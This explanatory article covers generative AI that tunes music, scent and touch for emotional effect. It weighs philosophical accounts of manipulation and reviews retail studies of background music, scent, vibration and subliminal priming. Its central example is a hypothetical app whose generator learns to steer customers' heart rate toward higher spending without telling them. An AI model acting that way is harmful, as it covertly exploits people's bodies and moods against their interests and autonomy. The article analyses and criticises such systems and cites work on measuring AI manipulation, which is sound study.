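# Generative AI that optimizes images, sound, scent and touch for emotional effect

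## What is emotional optimization without words, and when is it manipulation?

Emotional optimization without words means adjusting pictures, music, tone of voice, scent or touch until they produce a chosen feeling in people, usually because that feeling leads to something else, such as a purchase or a vote. Composers, perfumers and shopkeepers have long done this by hand. With generative AI, software that makes new images, sounds or other material on demand, a program can make a new version for each person, measure what the person does, and use the result to adjust the next version. The topic covers any *stimulus*, meaning anything presented to the senses, including the *non-verbal channel* of a message, meaning everything except the words.

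In a hypothetical shopping app, a generative model composes background music while each customer browses. The app logs what each customer spends, and over several weeks the model shifts the music toward the tempo, key and instruments that tended to precede larger purchases. One customer ends up with slow piano, another with brisk electronic music. Nobody at the company chose the piano or could say why it helps. The app makes no false claims about its products and gives no reasons to buy them. Whether the company is manipulating its customers depends on what counts as manipulation, and the main philosophical accounts disagree sharply about music.

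### Generating, selecting and tuning

The app does several things that are easy to confuse. *Generating* an emotional stimulus only means making one. A model can produce calm piano on a rainy afternoon when someone asks for it, without anyone knowing whether the music calms people. *Selecting* means testing finished stimuli and keeping the ones that work. A company could play fifty tracks to fifty groups of customers and keep the one that led to the most sales, even if human composers wrote all fifty. *Tuning* a generator means feeding people's measured reactions back into the model that makes the music, so that its later output scores higher. Tuning aims to increase a number called the *reward signal*, which in the app is the size of the basket.

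Selection finds the best item in an existing stock, while tuning changes what the stock contains and may produce sounds that no catalogue holds. Evidence about one activity therefore does not carry over to another. A finding that a human-made playlist lengthens shopping trips is weak evidence of what a tuned generator could do, and a finding that listeners enjoy machine-made music is even weaker evidence.

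An algorithm that selects content by its effect on people can raise the question of manipulation even if no person deliberately chose that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and interface designs and keeps whatever increases a target behavior, such as voting for a candidate or buying a product. Such an algorithm could plausibly settle on elements that everyone would call manipulative if a person had deliberately chosen them.

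Psychologists often describe feelings on two scales. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal* from calm to excited. Terror is unpleasant and excited, while contentment is pleasant and calm. The scales suit engineers because they turn a vague instruction like "cheer her up" into a pair of numbers. But they are coarse. Anger and fear land in nearly the same place, yet they lead people to do different things. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which anger sometimes makes people argue back, while guilt makes them agree. The shopping app needs neither scale. If its reward is how much a customer spends, it can work through the customer's feelings without containing any representation of them.

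The app is also a *closed loop*: it presents a stimulus, measures the person's reaction, and uses the measurement to choose or make the next stimulus. A DJ does the same when watching the dance floor to decide what to play next. A film score doesn't work this way after the film is released, because the music stays the same however the audience reacts. A generator can learn from its measurements in several ways, but in all of them the person's reaction affects what they hear next.

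### Four cases

The accounts of manipulation are easier to compare when each one faces the same examples.

- **A film score.** Low strings swell before a door opens, and the audience feels dread.
- **Music therapy.** A therapist plays for an anxious patient who has asked for help, and slows the tempo as the patient settles.
- **Supermarket music.** A manager picks slow tracks so that shoppers will walk more slowly, stay longer and buy more. Suppose that it works.
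- **A pulse-tuned app.** The shopping app gains access to the customer's smartwatch, and its generator learns which music brings that customer's heart rate to the level at which the customer spends most.

The therapist and the app both run a closed loop, in which they watch a person's body and adjust what they do in response. If the app is worse than the therapist, the loop cannot be the only reason. The app's sensor is also cruder than it looks, because a fast pulse indicates arousal but gives little indication of whether the feeling is pleasant. The generator would treat a delighted customer and an alarmed one alike as long as they added more to their baskets.

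### Bypassing reason

Many people first think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a strict version of this definition excludes guilt trips and nagging. Strictly, bypassing reason means producing behavior with no input from deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if the popular stories about it were true. Victims of guilt trips and nagging do deliberate, and so does everyone in the four cases who has a decision to make. The shopper still considers the cheese, and the app's customer still weighs up the jacket. The music influences their deliberation without replacing it, so by the strict standard even the pulse-tuned app is not manipulative.

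A looser reading counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Because a minor chord affects listeners without giving them an argument, the score would count as manipulative. So would the therapy session, the supermarket and the app, along with lullabies and national anthems. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same objection with the examples of graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what the candidate is like on an ordinary day.

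El-Sayed and colleagues use a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby that helps sort out the musical cases. An influence can be *reason-bypassing*, when it works below a person's awareness, or *reason-countering*, when the person feels the emotion or desire but it conflicts with their judgment. The supermarket's tempo bypasses reason if shoppers never notice that they have slowed down. The app might also bypass reason, or it might counter it by exciting a customer who knows that the jacket is too expensive. The distinction describes how music affects people, but it isn't enough to determine which music is objectionable.

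Defenders can narrow the charge in several ways. One is to define reason broadly enough to include feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues lean this way, and cite an argument that emotional considerations belong in sound deliberation. The dread in the cinema then counts as a way of grasping that the character behind the door is in danger. But defenders would still need a way to tell which appeals to emotion are bad, and the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to provide one.

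Other philosophers define manipulation by the damage it does to reasoning, rather than by whether it bypasses reasoning. Jason Hanna proposes that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes it as a process that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that the manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason in order to interfere with their efforts to respond to their reasons. These views handle music much better. The film's strings don't worsen a decision, because the audience isn't making one. The patient has a reason to become calmer, and the therapist helps them do so. In the app, the reward rises with spending whether or not the customer has any reason to buy, so Gorin's description fits closely. Renzo's fits too, if the bass line caused the excitement and the customer reasons competently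 from "this jacket excites me" to a purchase. The supermarket is still hard to classify. A shopper who lingers may buy things on impulse or may compare prices more carefully, and the verdict depends on which happens more. All these views also need to specify which reasons count, since prudence, morality and a person's own current aims can conflict.

A last reply keeps the broad definition of manipulation but doesn't treat all manipulation as wrong. One view in the encyclopedia is that manipulation is presumed wrong except in certain settings, such as drama that plays on the emotions. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life. This reply allows a film score to be manipulative without being wrong, but it also means that calling the app manipulative adds very little to a complaint against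 it.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation by the target's awareness, whereas older accounts focus on rationality. They describe it as hidden influence on someone's decision-making, which the target does not notice or which defeats assumptions that people normally and reliably depend on. Much of their argument rests on two examples about martinis. In the first, friends of a person who ought not to drink parade martinis in front of them, and the person gives in. This is not manipulation, even though the desire is a bad one, because the pressure is in plain view. In the second, friends quietly post articles about calories where the drinker will see them, and the drinker decides to abstain. The friends have manipulated the drinker because they hid their influence, even though it led to a better decision.

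Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has objected that hiddenness is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that prints frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there and how they work. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

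That reply covers two of the musical cases. Everyone in a cinema knows that the strings are there to frighten them, and a patient knows roughly what the therapist is doing. The supermarket case is less clear. Shoppers hear the music, and most would probably suppose that it is there to make the place pleasant, though some would guess more. The manager also plays the same music for everybody. Susser and colleagues think targeting makes manipulation worse, so untargeted hidden influence still counts as manipulation but is less worrying. The app has every feature on their list: its purpose is hidden, it exploits a vulnerability, and it tailors the exploitation to one person's body.

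The customer can hear the music but does not know its purpose. Recent work on AI emphasizes this kind of hidden purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see. By that definition, music can be part of a covert influence even when the customer hears it.

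If manipulation has to be hidden, an app could stop manipulating its users by displaying the notice "This music adapts to your pulse to increase your spending." Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks this is mistaken. He imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she still begins to doubt her decision. Klenk adds that whether a person manipulates should depend on what that person does, not on whether the target finds out. He also worries that if hiddenness is the whole problem, policymakers will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the manipulators.

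Susser and colleagues answer cases like Zaire's by arguing that someone who knows about an influence either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it but does not, and so is moved by bad reasons. This answer has some force for temptation and guilt, but it fits music poorly, because a quickened pulse is not a reason and an app that leaves every option open does not coerce anyone. Much depends on the factual question of whether knowing a tune's purpose gives listeners any control over its effect. The hidden-influence account is right about what matters if a notice changes how customers respond, but if they read it and spend just as much, disclosure has not reduced the influence.

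### Faulty feelings

Robert Noggle focuses on the state in which influence leaves its target. In a 1996 paper he argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulators try to make other people's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it fixes on something that matters little to the choice at hand. His 2025 book widens this into the Mistake Account, which also covers nagging and similar pressure. He argues that pressure works when it gets people to act against their better judgment, and that this too is a mistake.

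The film score passes this test because dread suits the scene. The therapy also passes, since the patient's anxiety was out of proportion and the music brings it closer to what the situation warrants. The app seems to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples of manipulative tactics include putting someone into an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is, which is what happens to a customer who mistakes excitement from the music for enthusiasm about a jacket.

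The account is harder to apply to background stimuli such as supermarket music. Fear is about something, so one can ask whether that thing is dangerous. A shopper's relaxed mood is not about anything, so it is hard to see how it could fail to suit the situation. It becomes a mistake only when the shopper transfers the feeling to the goods or loses track of time. One therefore cannot use the account to judge a background stimulus without first finding out how the mood it creates affects people.

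Theorists also disagree about whose ideals count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* states Noggle's earlier theory in terms of the norms that the *influencer* endorses, and a generator endorses none. On this version, if the company's managers sincerely believe that everyone would be happier with another jacket, they manipulate no one, because they are not trying to induce anything they regard as faulty. Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill looks to the target's self-interest. Either standard can be applied to a machine, but only by settling what a customer has good reason to want.

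### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal moves the test back to the influencer and requires less. Someone acts manipulatively when they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. Klenk first called this careless influence. In the post *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that "careless" misled people because it suggested lazy bunglers, when many manipulators plan with great care. The post speaks instead of an indifference view, since the manipulator is indifferent to showing the target any reasons.

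This account fits a tuned generator best. The generator's reward includes a term for spending but none for whether the customer learns anything relevant to the purchase. If music that revealed the jacket's poor stitching sold more jackets, tuning would favor it, just as it favors music that reveals nothing. Because this indifference is visible in the reward signal, nobody has to decide what the machine wants or whether the customer's mood is a mistake.

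By the same reasoning, the supermarket manager is manipulative, and the therapist may be too. Klenk says that parents and well-meaning planners often care whether people have reasons to act, but not whether their chosen method reveals those reasons. The same is true of a therapist who slows the tempo because it works, unless the treatment includes showing the patient why calm is warranted. A film composer who wants to make the audience jump is also manipulative, unless they want the strings to reveal something about the scene as well.

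Klenk's definition covers nearly as much as the loose version of "bypassing reason". He accepts this because calling an influence manipulation, in his sense, doesn't condemn it, and whether it is wrong has to be argued separately. He suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children.

### Intention, and the four marks of manipulation by AI

Most of these theories assume that a manipulator has a mind. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. The company running the app intends to increase sales, but it didn't choose the slow piano and may not know that the app is playing it. Marcia Baron's weaker condition suits this case. She requires only that a manipulator aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants, and be reckless about the means. A company that gives a generator a customer's heart rate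 and a sales target, and never checks what the generator does with them, looks reckless in her sense.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) start from systems whose designers did not set out to manipulate anyone. They identify four characteristics of manipulation but do not claim that these together define it.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. The paper defines this precisely with causal influence diagrams, which show a system's actions, its surroundings and its reward as points joined by arrows. A system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions to its reward through that thing. In the app, the path runs from music to the customer's bodily arousal, then to spending and then to reward, so the design creates an incentive to control that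 arousal. A system may still not act on an incentive, because its training may be too short or its data too limited.

A system has **intent**, as Carroll and colleagues use the word, if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect its objective. It need not be conscious. One definition they review, inspired by criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and gained from it. The app meets all of these conditions except perhaps foresight, because a simple generator may contain no model of the customer. Another approach is to check whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One could test this by retraining the generator on customers who spend less when their pulse rises. If the music changes to calm them, the system was selecting music for its effect, and the earlier pattern was not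 an accident.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking them, because asking whether an app altered their mood encourages them to say yes. It is also unclear what people must be unaware of for a system to count as covert. A customer may know that the music is machine-made but not that it adapts, or know that it adapts but not toward what goal.

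**Harm** causes the most difficulty. Carroll and colleagues discuss an earlier definition that counts bypassed deliberation and faulty mental states as harms, and report that its inventors admit it might include a harmless story that plays on the emotions. The same would apply to a film score. Another proposal says that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, so the result depends on what "without it" means. For the app, the comparison might be silence, an ordinary playlist, or the same generator before tuning, and a customer could be worse off compared with one of these and better off compared with another. A third proposal defines a *delicate state*, the part of a person that a system should have no incentive to change. The paper mentions moods as a candidate, which would rule out a product that works entirely by altering them.

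The marks were made for AI systems, but they can also be applied to the human cases by replacing the training reward with the person's motive.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film score | The composer gains by moving the audience | The composer plans the effect | Low, since audiences expect it | Seldom any |
| Music therapy | The therapist succeeds if the patient improves | The therapist plans it, and the patient shares the aim | Low, if the therapist explains the method | Usually a benefit, with some risk of distress |
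| Supermarket music | The store gains from longer visits | The manager plans it | The music is audible, its purpose mostly unknown | Small sums, hard to trace |
| Pulse-tuned app | Reward runs through the customer's bodily state | Testable by retraining on different reactions | High, unless the company discloses the aim | Depends on the comparison chosen |

Incentive and intent are present in nearly every entry in the table, so they cannot distinguish the therapist from the app. The distinction depends mostly on covertness and harm, the two marks that are hardest to measure.

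### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from what a person was persuaded to do. For example, an app that persuades someone to diet can leave them with an eating disorder even if all its arguments were sound. *Process harm* comes from the way the persuasion worked. They argue that manipulation injures a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking even when everything turns out well. Rational persuasion does no process harm, though it can still cause outcome harm.

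Music can harm people's wellbeing without harming their autonomy, and the reverse. A therapist may, with the patient's full consent, play a song that brings back a bereavement and ruins the patient's week. A shopping app that measures a customer's pulse may use music to sell them a warm winter coat that is fairly priced and that they wear happily for ten years. On the usual view, the app has still harmed the customer's autonomy. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, which treats online manipulation as covert influence through information technology, accepts that it can cost people money but argues that the deeper harm is the challenge to their autonomy. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) separates the Kantian objection, that manipulation takes away people's agency and insults their dignity, from the welfarist one, that it replaces the choices of people who know their own lives with the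 choices of outsiders who know less. The welfarist objection applies with some force to the shopping app, which has data on the customer's pulse but not on their rent.

Not everyone accepts that the process does harm in itself. Sarah Buss has argued that manipulation does not undermine autonomy in the way people suppose, because the target still makes a choice and manipulation usually depends on that choice. She also thinks much manipulation is benign, and her main example is courtship. A candlelit dinner with well-chosen music could be a case of this.

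The definition of process harm also has a gap, at least for non-verbal stimuli. El-Sayed and colleagues limit their paper to text, though they note that parts of it extend to voice and images. They count an output as manipulative only if it exploits cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information. A tune doesn't misrepresent information, so it can meet this requirement only if the habit of judging goods by one's own mood counts as a heuristic. Counting it is reasonable, but the definition doesn't explicitly include it.

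The authorities also disagree about failed attempts. Susser and colleagues count an act as manipulation only if it succeeds, so if the music has no effect on the customer's decisions, the company has only attempted to manipulate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper on testing chatbots, hold that manipulation always does process harm, and that attempts can harm people regardless of their effect. In their scheme, outcome harm requires both a successful influence and a result that goes against the target's interests. An app whose tuned music doesn't raise spending would therefore pass an outcome test but might still fail a process test.

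A bank could run the same generator on the same heart-rate data but reward it when customers spend *less*, and a year later they might be pleased with their savings. The music would still work on the body without giving them reasons to save. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think bad outcomes are the only objection to manipulation, so the bank's method could still be objectionable. Consent matters more than whether the system rewards spending or saving. Carroll and colleagues observe that a person can meaningfully agree to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to steer them toward learning more mathematics. A customer who turns on the bank's music knowing what it does, and can turn it off, is in roughly the same position as the therapist's patient. A customer who gets the feature by default is not, even if they save more.

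## How much do music, scent and touch change what people do?

In 1982 the marketing researcher Ronald Milliman reported that supermarket shoppers walked more slowly and spent more when the store played slow music than when it played fast music. Researchers have since tested many other kinds of music, smells, colors and vibrations on customers. People designed or picked every stimulus in these experiments, and none adapted to the person who received it, so the results are only a baseline for generated or tuned stimuli. If carefully chosen music raises sales by a few percent, a claim that generated music raises them by 40 percent needs very good evidence.

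### Tempo, from one supermarket to 140 stores

Milliman's experiment ran for nine weeks in one supermarket, which played slow music, fast music or none on different days. According to the podcast Skeptoid, sales were 38.2 percent higher on slow-music days than on fast-music days, and few shoppers recalled the music when researchers asked them on the way out. Fast music may have caused some of the difference in sales by lowering them.

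Later field tests have found less consistent effects of tempo. Duncan Herrington (1996), in *Effects of music in service environments*, found no observable effect of tempo or volume in another supermarket, although shoppers' liking for the music did affect how long they stayed and how much they spent. Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011), in *It is all in the mix*, tested tempo together with mode, meaning whether a piece is in a major key, which tends to sound happy to Western listeners, or a minor key, which tends to sound sad. Three Swiss department stores played pop and rock songs slower than 95 beats a minute or faster than 135, in major or minor keys. The Milliman effect appeared only in minor keys, where sales were higher with slow songs than with fast ones.

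That experiment has a weakness common in this literature. Sixty checkouts logged their sales every hour, but all three stores played the same music at the same time, and the experiment lasted only twelve days. Each of the four kinds of music therefore got one Thursday, one Friday and one Saturday. A street festival or a rival's sale on one of those days would affect every checkout at once and look like an effect of the music. Knoferle and colleagues adjusted for the weather, the week and the day of the week, but these adjustments can't make up for having only three days of data for each kind of music.

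Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman (2025), in *Background Music in Retail*, avoided this problem by assigning each store to a single tempo. A beauty retailer let them use all 140 of its shops in the Netherlands for six weeks. Seventy played slow music and seventy played fast, from playlists professionally built to differ only in tempo. They balanced the two groups on store type and the previous year's sales. They expected slow music to increase sales, but overall sales were slightly lower in the slow-music stores. The difference was well within chance (p = 0.67, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about two times in three if tempo had no effect).

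This null result is precise enough to rule out a large gain. The retailer converted its sales from euros into index units to hide the real figures, and the published regression implies that most stores sold between about 200 and 500 units a week. The standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 41 units to a gain of about 26. Slow music could still raise this chain's sales by a few percent, but not by anything close to 38 percent.

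Krywuczky and colleagues put more emphasis on a second result, that slow music raised sales to members of the loyalty program (p = 0.013). This result deserves caution because the researchers also analyzed spending per customer and new memberships but left those results out for lack of space. Four separate tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a nearly one-in-five chance of producing at least one false positive. The member figure is also higher in quiet stores than in busy ones, which would be strange for a sum of money and suggests that it is a share of sales, which can rise because non-members bought less.

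There is better field evidence on whether playing any music beats silence. *Understanding How Music Influences Shopping on Weekdays and Weekends* (2022), by Carl-Philip Ahlbom and colleagues, found that pleasant music raised supermarket sales on weekdays but not on weekends. RetailWire reports a weekday gain of more than 10 percent, based on an analysis of 150,000 shopping trips in Stockholm. The proposed explanation is that music makes tired weekday shoppers feel better, so they buy more freely.

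The University of Bath's press release *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more but only on weekdays* reports that the two types of music did equally well. This matters more for tuning than the headline figure does, because tuning a generator can help only if some music works better than other music. If any pleasant music produces the whole gain, tuning can add little. However, two types are a tiny sample of possible music.

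### French music and German wine

The best-known experiment on how music affects a particular choice took place at a supermarket wine display. In *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) played French and German music on alternate days for two weeks. The display held four French wines and four nearly identical German ones, with flags, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds*. Shoppers bought 40 French bottles and 8 German ones on French-music days, and 12 French and 22 German on German-music days.

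French wine's share of sales thus rose from about a third to five in six, a very large change for this field. But the result rests on 82 bottles, and the choice was very easy to influence because the products were matched and most shoppers had little reason to prefer one. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) describes a larger field replication in which researchers observed 435 visitors to a wine store and found that the music had no significant effect on what they bought. People who go to a specialist shop may already know what they want. The original result may also have been partly luck, and the two experiments can't separate these explanations.

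Charles Areni and a colleague compared classical music with Top Forty hits in an American wine store over two months. *The influence of background music on shopping behavior* reports that classical music led customers to spend more, apparently by choosing more expensive wine rather than buying more of it.

### Scent and vibration

Two field experiments on scent in bookstores had conflicting results. A pleasant scent increased browsing and buying in a Belgian store, but a randomized trial of chocolate scent in a Canadian store found no evidence of any effect on sales. The Canadian researchers suggested that whether a scent works may depend on the setting and the choices open to customers.

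The most careful work on touch tests phone vibration. In *Good Vibrations*, Hadi and Valenzuela (2020) asked people to take as many steps as possible in four minutes while carrying a phone. An experimenter in another room sent encouraging texts such as "You're doing great!" The phone beeped with each text, and for half the participants it also vibrated. The beep group averaged 449 steps and the vibration group 524, about 17 percent more. In a second experiment with smartwatches, step counts were 256 with beeps, 371 with vibration and 332 with both.

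In a third experiment, people installed an app that sent nine healthy-living reminders over a day. Those whose reminders vibrated reported more exercise (41 minutes versus 35) and drinking more water (6.5 glasses versus 5) than those whose reminders didn't. Only 137 of the 323 people who installed the app finished the study, and the results were self-reported.

Vibration didn't change people's mood or arousal in these experiments. Hadi and Valenzuela attribute its effect on behavior to *social presence*, the sense that a real person with intentions is behind a message, though the difference in social presence was only marginal in the app experiment (p = 0.09). Several of the main comparisons have p-values close to the conventional cutoff of 0.05, as one would expect from fairly small samples, so a large replication is needed. Participants had also agreed to do the tasks, so a vibration that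 helps someone take more steps may not make them more likely to buy something.

### The pooled estimates

The meta-analysis *Calibrating 30 years of experimental research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017) averaged the results of 66 studies of music, scent and color, with 15,621 participants in total. It reports correlations (r), which the table converts to the more familiar effect size d. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. The conversion, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), assumes that the groups are equal in size. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

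| Comparison | Arousal | Pleasure | Satisfaction | Intentions and spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music against no music | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Scent against no scent | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Warm against cool colors | 0.32 | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.53 | −0.11 (not significant) |

In this table, pleasure means how good customers felt, and satisfaction means how they judged the shop. The last column combines actual spending with stated intentions to buy or return, so the meta-analysis has no figure for spending alone. Even with intentions included, that column has the smallest significant effect in the table, 0.11 for scent. At that size, a random customer from a scented shop would score higher than one from an unscented shop about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if scent had no effect.

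A later and larger synthesis on scent, Roschk and Hosseinpour's *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent* (2019), combined 671 effects and found that pleasant scents raise customer responses, including mood, evaluations and behavior, by 3 to 15 percent on average. Their statistical model predicts that spending rises by 3 percent under average conditions and 23 percent under an ideal combination of conditions. The ideal conditions include a simple, familiar scent that suits the shop, such as lavender in a French florist's. Roschk and Hosseinpour note that scent can reduce spending. It can also worsen a bad experience, such as a long wait or a complaint.

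Other syntheses also find positive effects, but they don't establish how much spending changes. *Setting the tone with the tune* (Garlin and Owen, 2006) found small-to-moderate effects of background music across 32 studies. *A meta-analytic comparison of scent effect between retailing and hospitality* (2024) covers 55 articles and found positive effects in both sectors, with stronger effects on thought and behavior in hospitality. *Beauty in the eyes of the beholder* (Oduro and De Nisco, 2024) compared color, lighting, layout and product display across 76 articles and found that display had the strongest effect.

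In the three online experiments that measured intentions, Roschk and colleagues found that music had an average effect of only d = 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Online music did raise pleasure, by about as much as music in physical shops. Three experiments are too few to settle whether music in a shopping app increases sales, but these don't suggest that it does.

### Routes from stimulus to choice

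Researchers have proposed several ways for a stimulus to affect a purchase, and they make different predictions.

The simplest explanation is **arousal**. Knoferle and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that fast music makes listeners report feeling more excited and can raise heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate. In theory, understimulated shoppers welcome this lift, and arousal then makes them respond more strongly to what they already like about the shop. In the pooled data, however, music had no reliable effect on arousal. Roschk and colleagues suspect that background music is too subtle to excite anyone over the noise of a shop. Color only partly fits the theory, since warm colors excite people but leave them less satisfied.

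Music can change shoppers' **pace** without affecting their emotions. Slow music makes people walk more slowly, which gives them time to notice more goods. Music may also distort their sense of time. In laboratory work that Knoferle and colleagues cite, a period filled with slow music seemed shorter than one filled with fast music, perhaps because fast music packs more events into memory. A shopper who thinks ten minutes have passed when fifteen have will stay longer. The effect on walking requires a physical shop, but music might still change how long someone scrolls through jackets on a phone.

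**Association** explains the wine results. French music brings France to mind, which makes French wine easier to think of. The Association for Psychological Science's *Background Music Influences Buying Behavior* describes later work by North and colleagues showing that music that evokes a concept can shift both what people choose and what they will pay. Classical music in the wine store could have worked this way, by suggesting expensive taste. Association can change a choice without changing how pleasant or excited anyone feels, so a researcher who measured only valence and arousal would miss it.

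In the last route, people use their **mood as information**. They often judge a thing by how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling that came from somewhere else for a reaction to the thing. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference largely disappeared if the caller first mentioned the weather. On this theory, a shopper who knows that music caused their good mood should discount it, so disclosure would work. But the theory is less secure than its fame suggests. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine tests of whether mood sways judgments of life satisfaction and found mostly small or unreliable effects.

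### Changed moods and unchanged purchases

The pooled figures also cast doubt on the idea that music works mainly by making people feel good. Music's correlation with pleasure is 0.098, but its correlation with satisfaction is 0.226, and scent shows the same pattern. If music raised satisfaction only by raising pleasure, its correlation with satisfaction would be the product of its correlation with pleasure and pleasure's correlation with satisfaction, so it couldn't be larger than 0.098. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different studies and only five measured music's effect on satisfaction. But it suggests that customers like a shop with music partly because they regard the music as a feature of the shop, like a comfortable chair.

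Changes in feeling also don't reliably predict changes in behavior. In samples with a high proportion of women, scent had its largest effect on pleasure (r = 0.176) but virtually none on intentions (r = −0.002). In samples with fewer women, it affected pleasure less and intentions slightly more. *Vibrotactile feedback in m-commerce* reports that phone vibration raised the satisfaction shoppers expected from a product but not their confidence in buying it. In Hadi and Valenzuela's experiments, behavior changed but mood did not.

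Even when mood and sales rise together, the change in mood can be small. Kanebridge News' *Shopping During the Week?* reports that weekday participants in research by Ahlbom and colleagues rated their mood 4.31 out of 7 with music and 3.96 without. The proposed explanation for the weekday effect, that mental effort drains a limited resource, is also uncertain. Martin Hagger and colleagues tested a standard version of that idea in 23 laboratories in 2016 and found almost no effect.

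A system that has learned to improve people's mood may not change what they buy, and if their purchases do change, emotion may not be the cause.

### Small studies and missing ones

Most experiments in this field are too small to reliably detect the effects they are looking for. The pooled estimate for scent and intentions combines 21 effects from 5,280 people, or about 250 per effect. If the true effect is d = 0.11, a study of 250 people has roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting it. A reliable test would need about 2,700 people. A study of 250 reaches statistical significance only if it observes an effect of at least about 0.25, more than twice the true size. If journals prefer significant results, many published estimates will therefore be too high, even if every researcher is honest.

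Roschk and colleagues checked for missing studies with a *fail-safe N*, the number of unpublished null results it would take to make the average effect non-significant. For scent and intentions that number was 129, above the recommended minimum of 115. For scent and arousal it was 49, below the recommended 80. The test is weak because it assumes that the missing studies average zero, when some may have found that scent hurt sales, and because it tests only whether an effect exists, not how large it is. Adding 21 unpublished null studies of typical size would halve the estimate for scent and intentions, to about 0.05. Only two of the 66 studies in the meta-analysis were unpublished papers, and nobody knows how many others exist.

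The effects also varied widely, with individual correlations between scent and intentions ranging from −0.15 to 0.46. The average was 0.04 in retail shops and 0.34 in services such as restaurants, but the services figure comes from only two studies. Laboratory simulations didn't produce reliably larger effects than real shops, which is mildly reassuring because critics often suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate effects.

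If scent really helps in some places and hurts in others, an optimizer that learned where it helps could comfortably beat the average effect. But if the variation in results is mostly noise from small studies, the optimizer would learn patterns that aren't real. The published experiments don't have enough data to tell which explanation is right.

### Stimuli below awareness

Shoppers in the wine aisle could hear the accordion without connecting it with the bottle in their hand. A *subliminal* stimulus is too brief or faint to perceive consciously, so the Los Angeles Times was wrong to suggest that the results lent new legitimacy to subliminal advertising. Nearly all the stimuli in this literature are likewise perceptible, though people may not connect them with what they do.

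The popular belief in subliminal advertising goes back to James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to see. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18 percent, but he never produced the data. In 1962 he admitted to *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and researchers now generally believe he made the experiment up.

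Nearly fifty years later, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus tested a more modest version of the claim. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006), they flashed the brand name Lipton Ice for 23 milliseconds at a time while students did an unrelated task on a computer. A control group saw scrambled letters instead. The students then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. Flashing the brand name made students more likely to pick Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers made some students thirsty with salty sweets, and the brand name again mainly affected those students.

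Follow-up studies found similar effects and more limits. Christina Bermeitinger and colleagues (2009) flashed the logo of a brand of glucose tablets during a computer game, and tired players then ate more of that brand. Thijs Verwijmeren, working with Karremans and others, found in 2011 that the flashes didn't make people more likely to choose a brand they already drank out of habit. In all these experiments, people already had a need and chose within minutes from a couple of options that could meet it. None of them shows that a hidden message can make people thirsty or get them to go shopping a week later.

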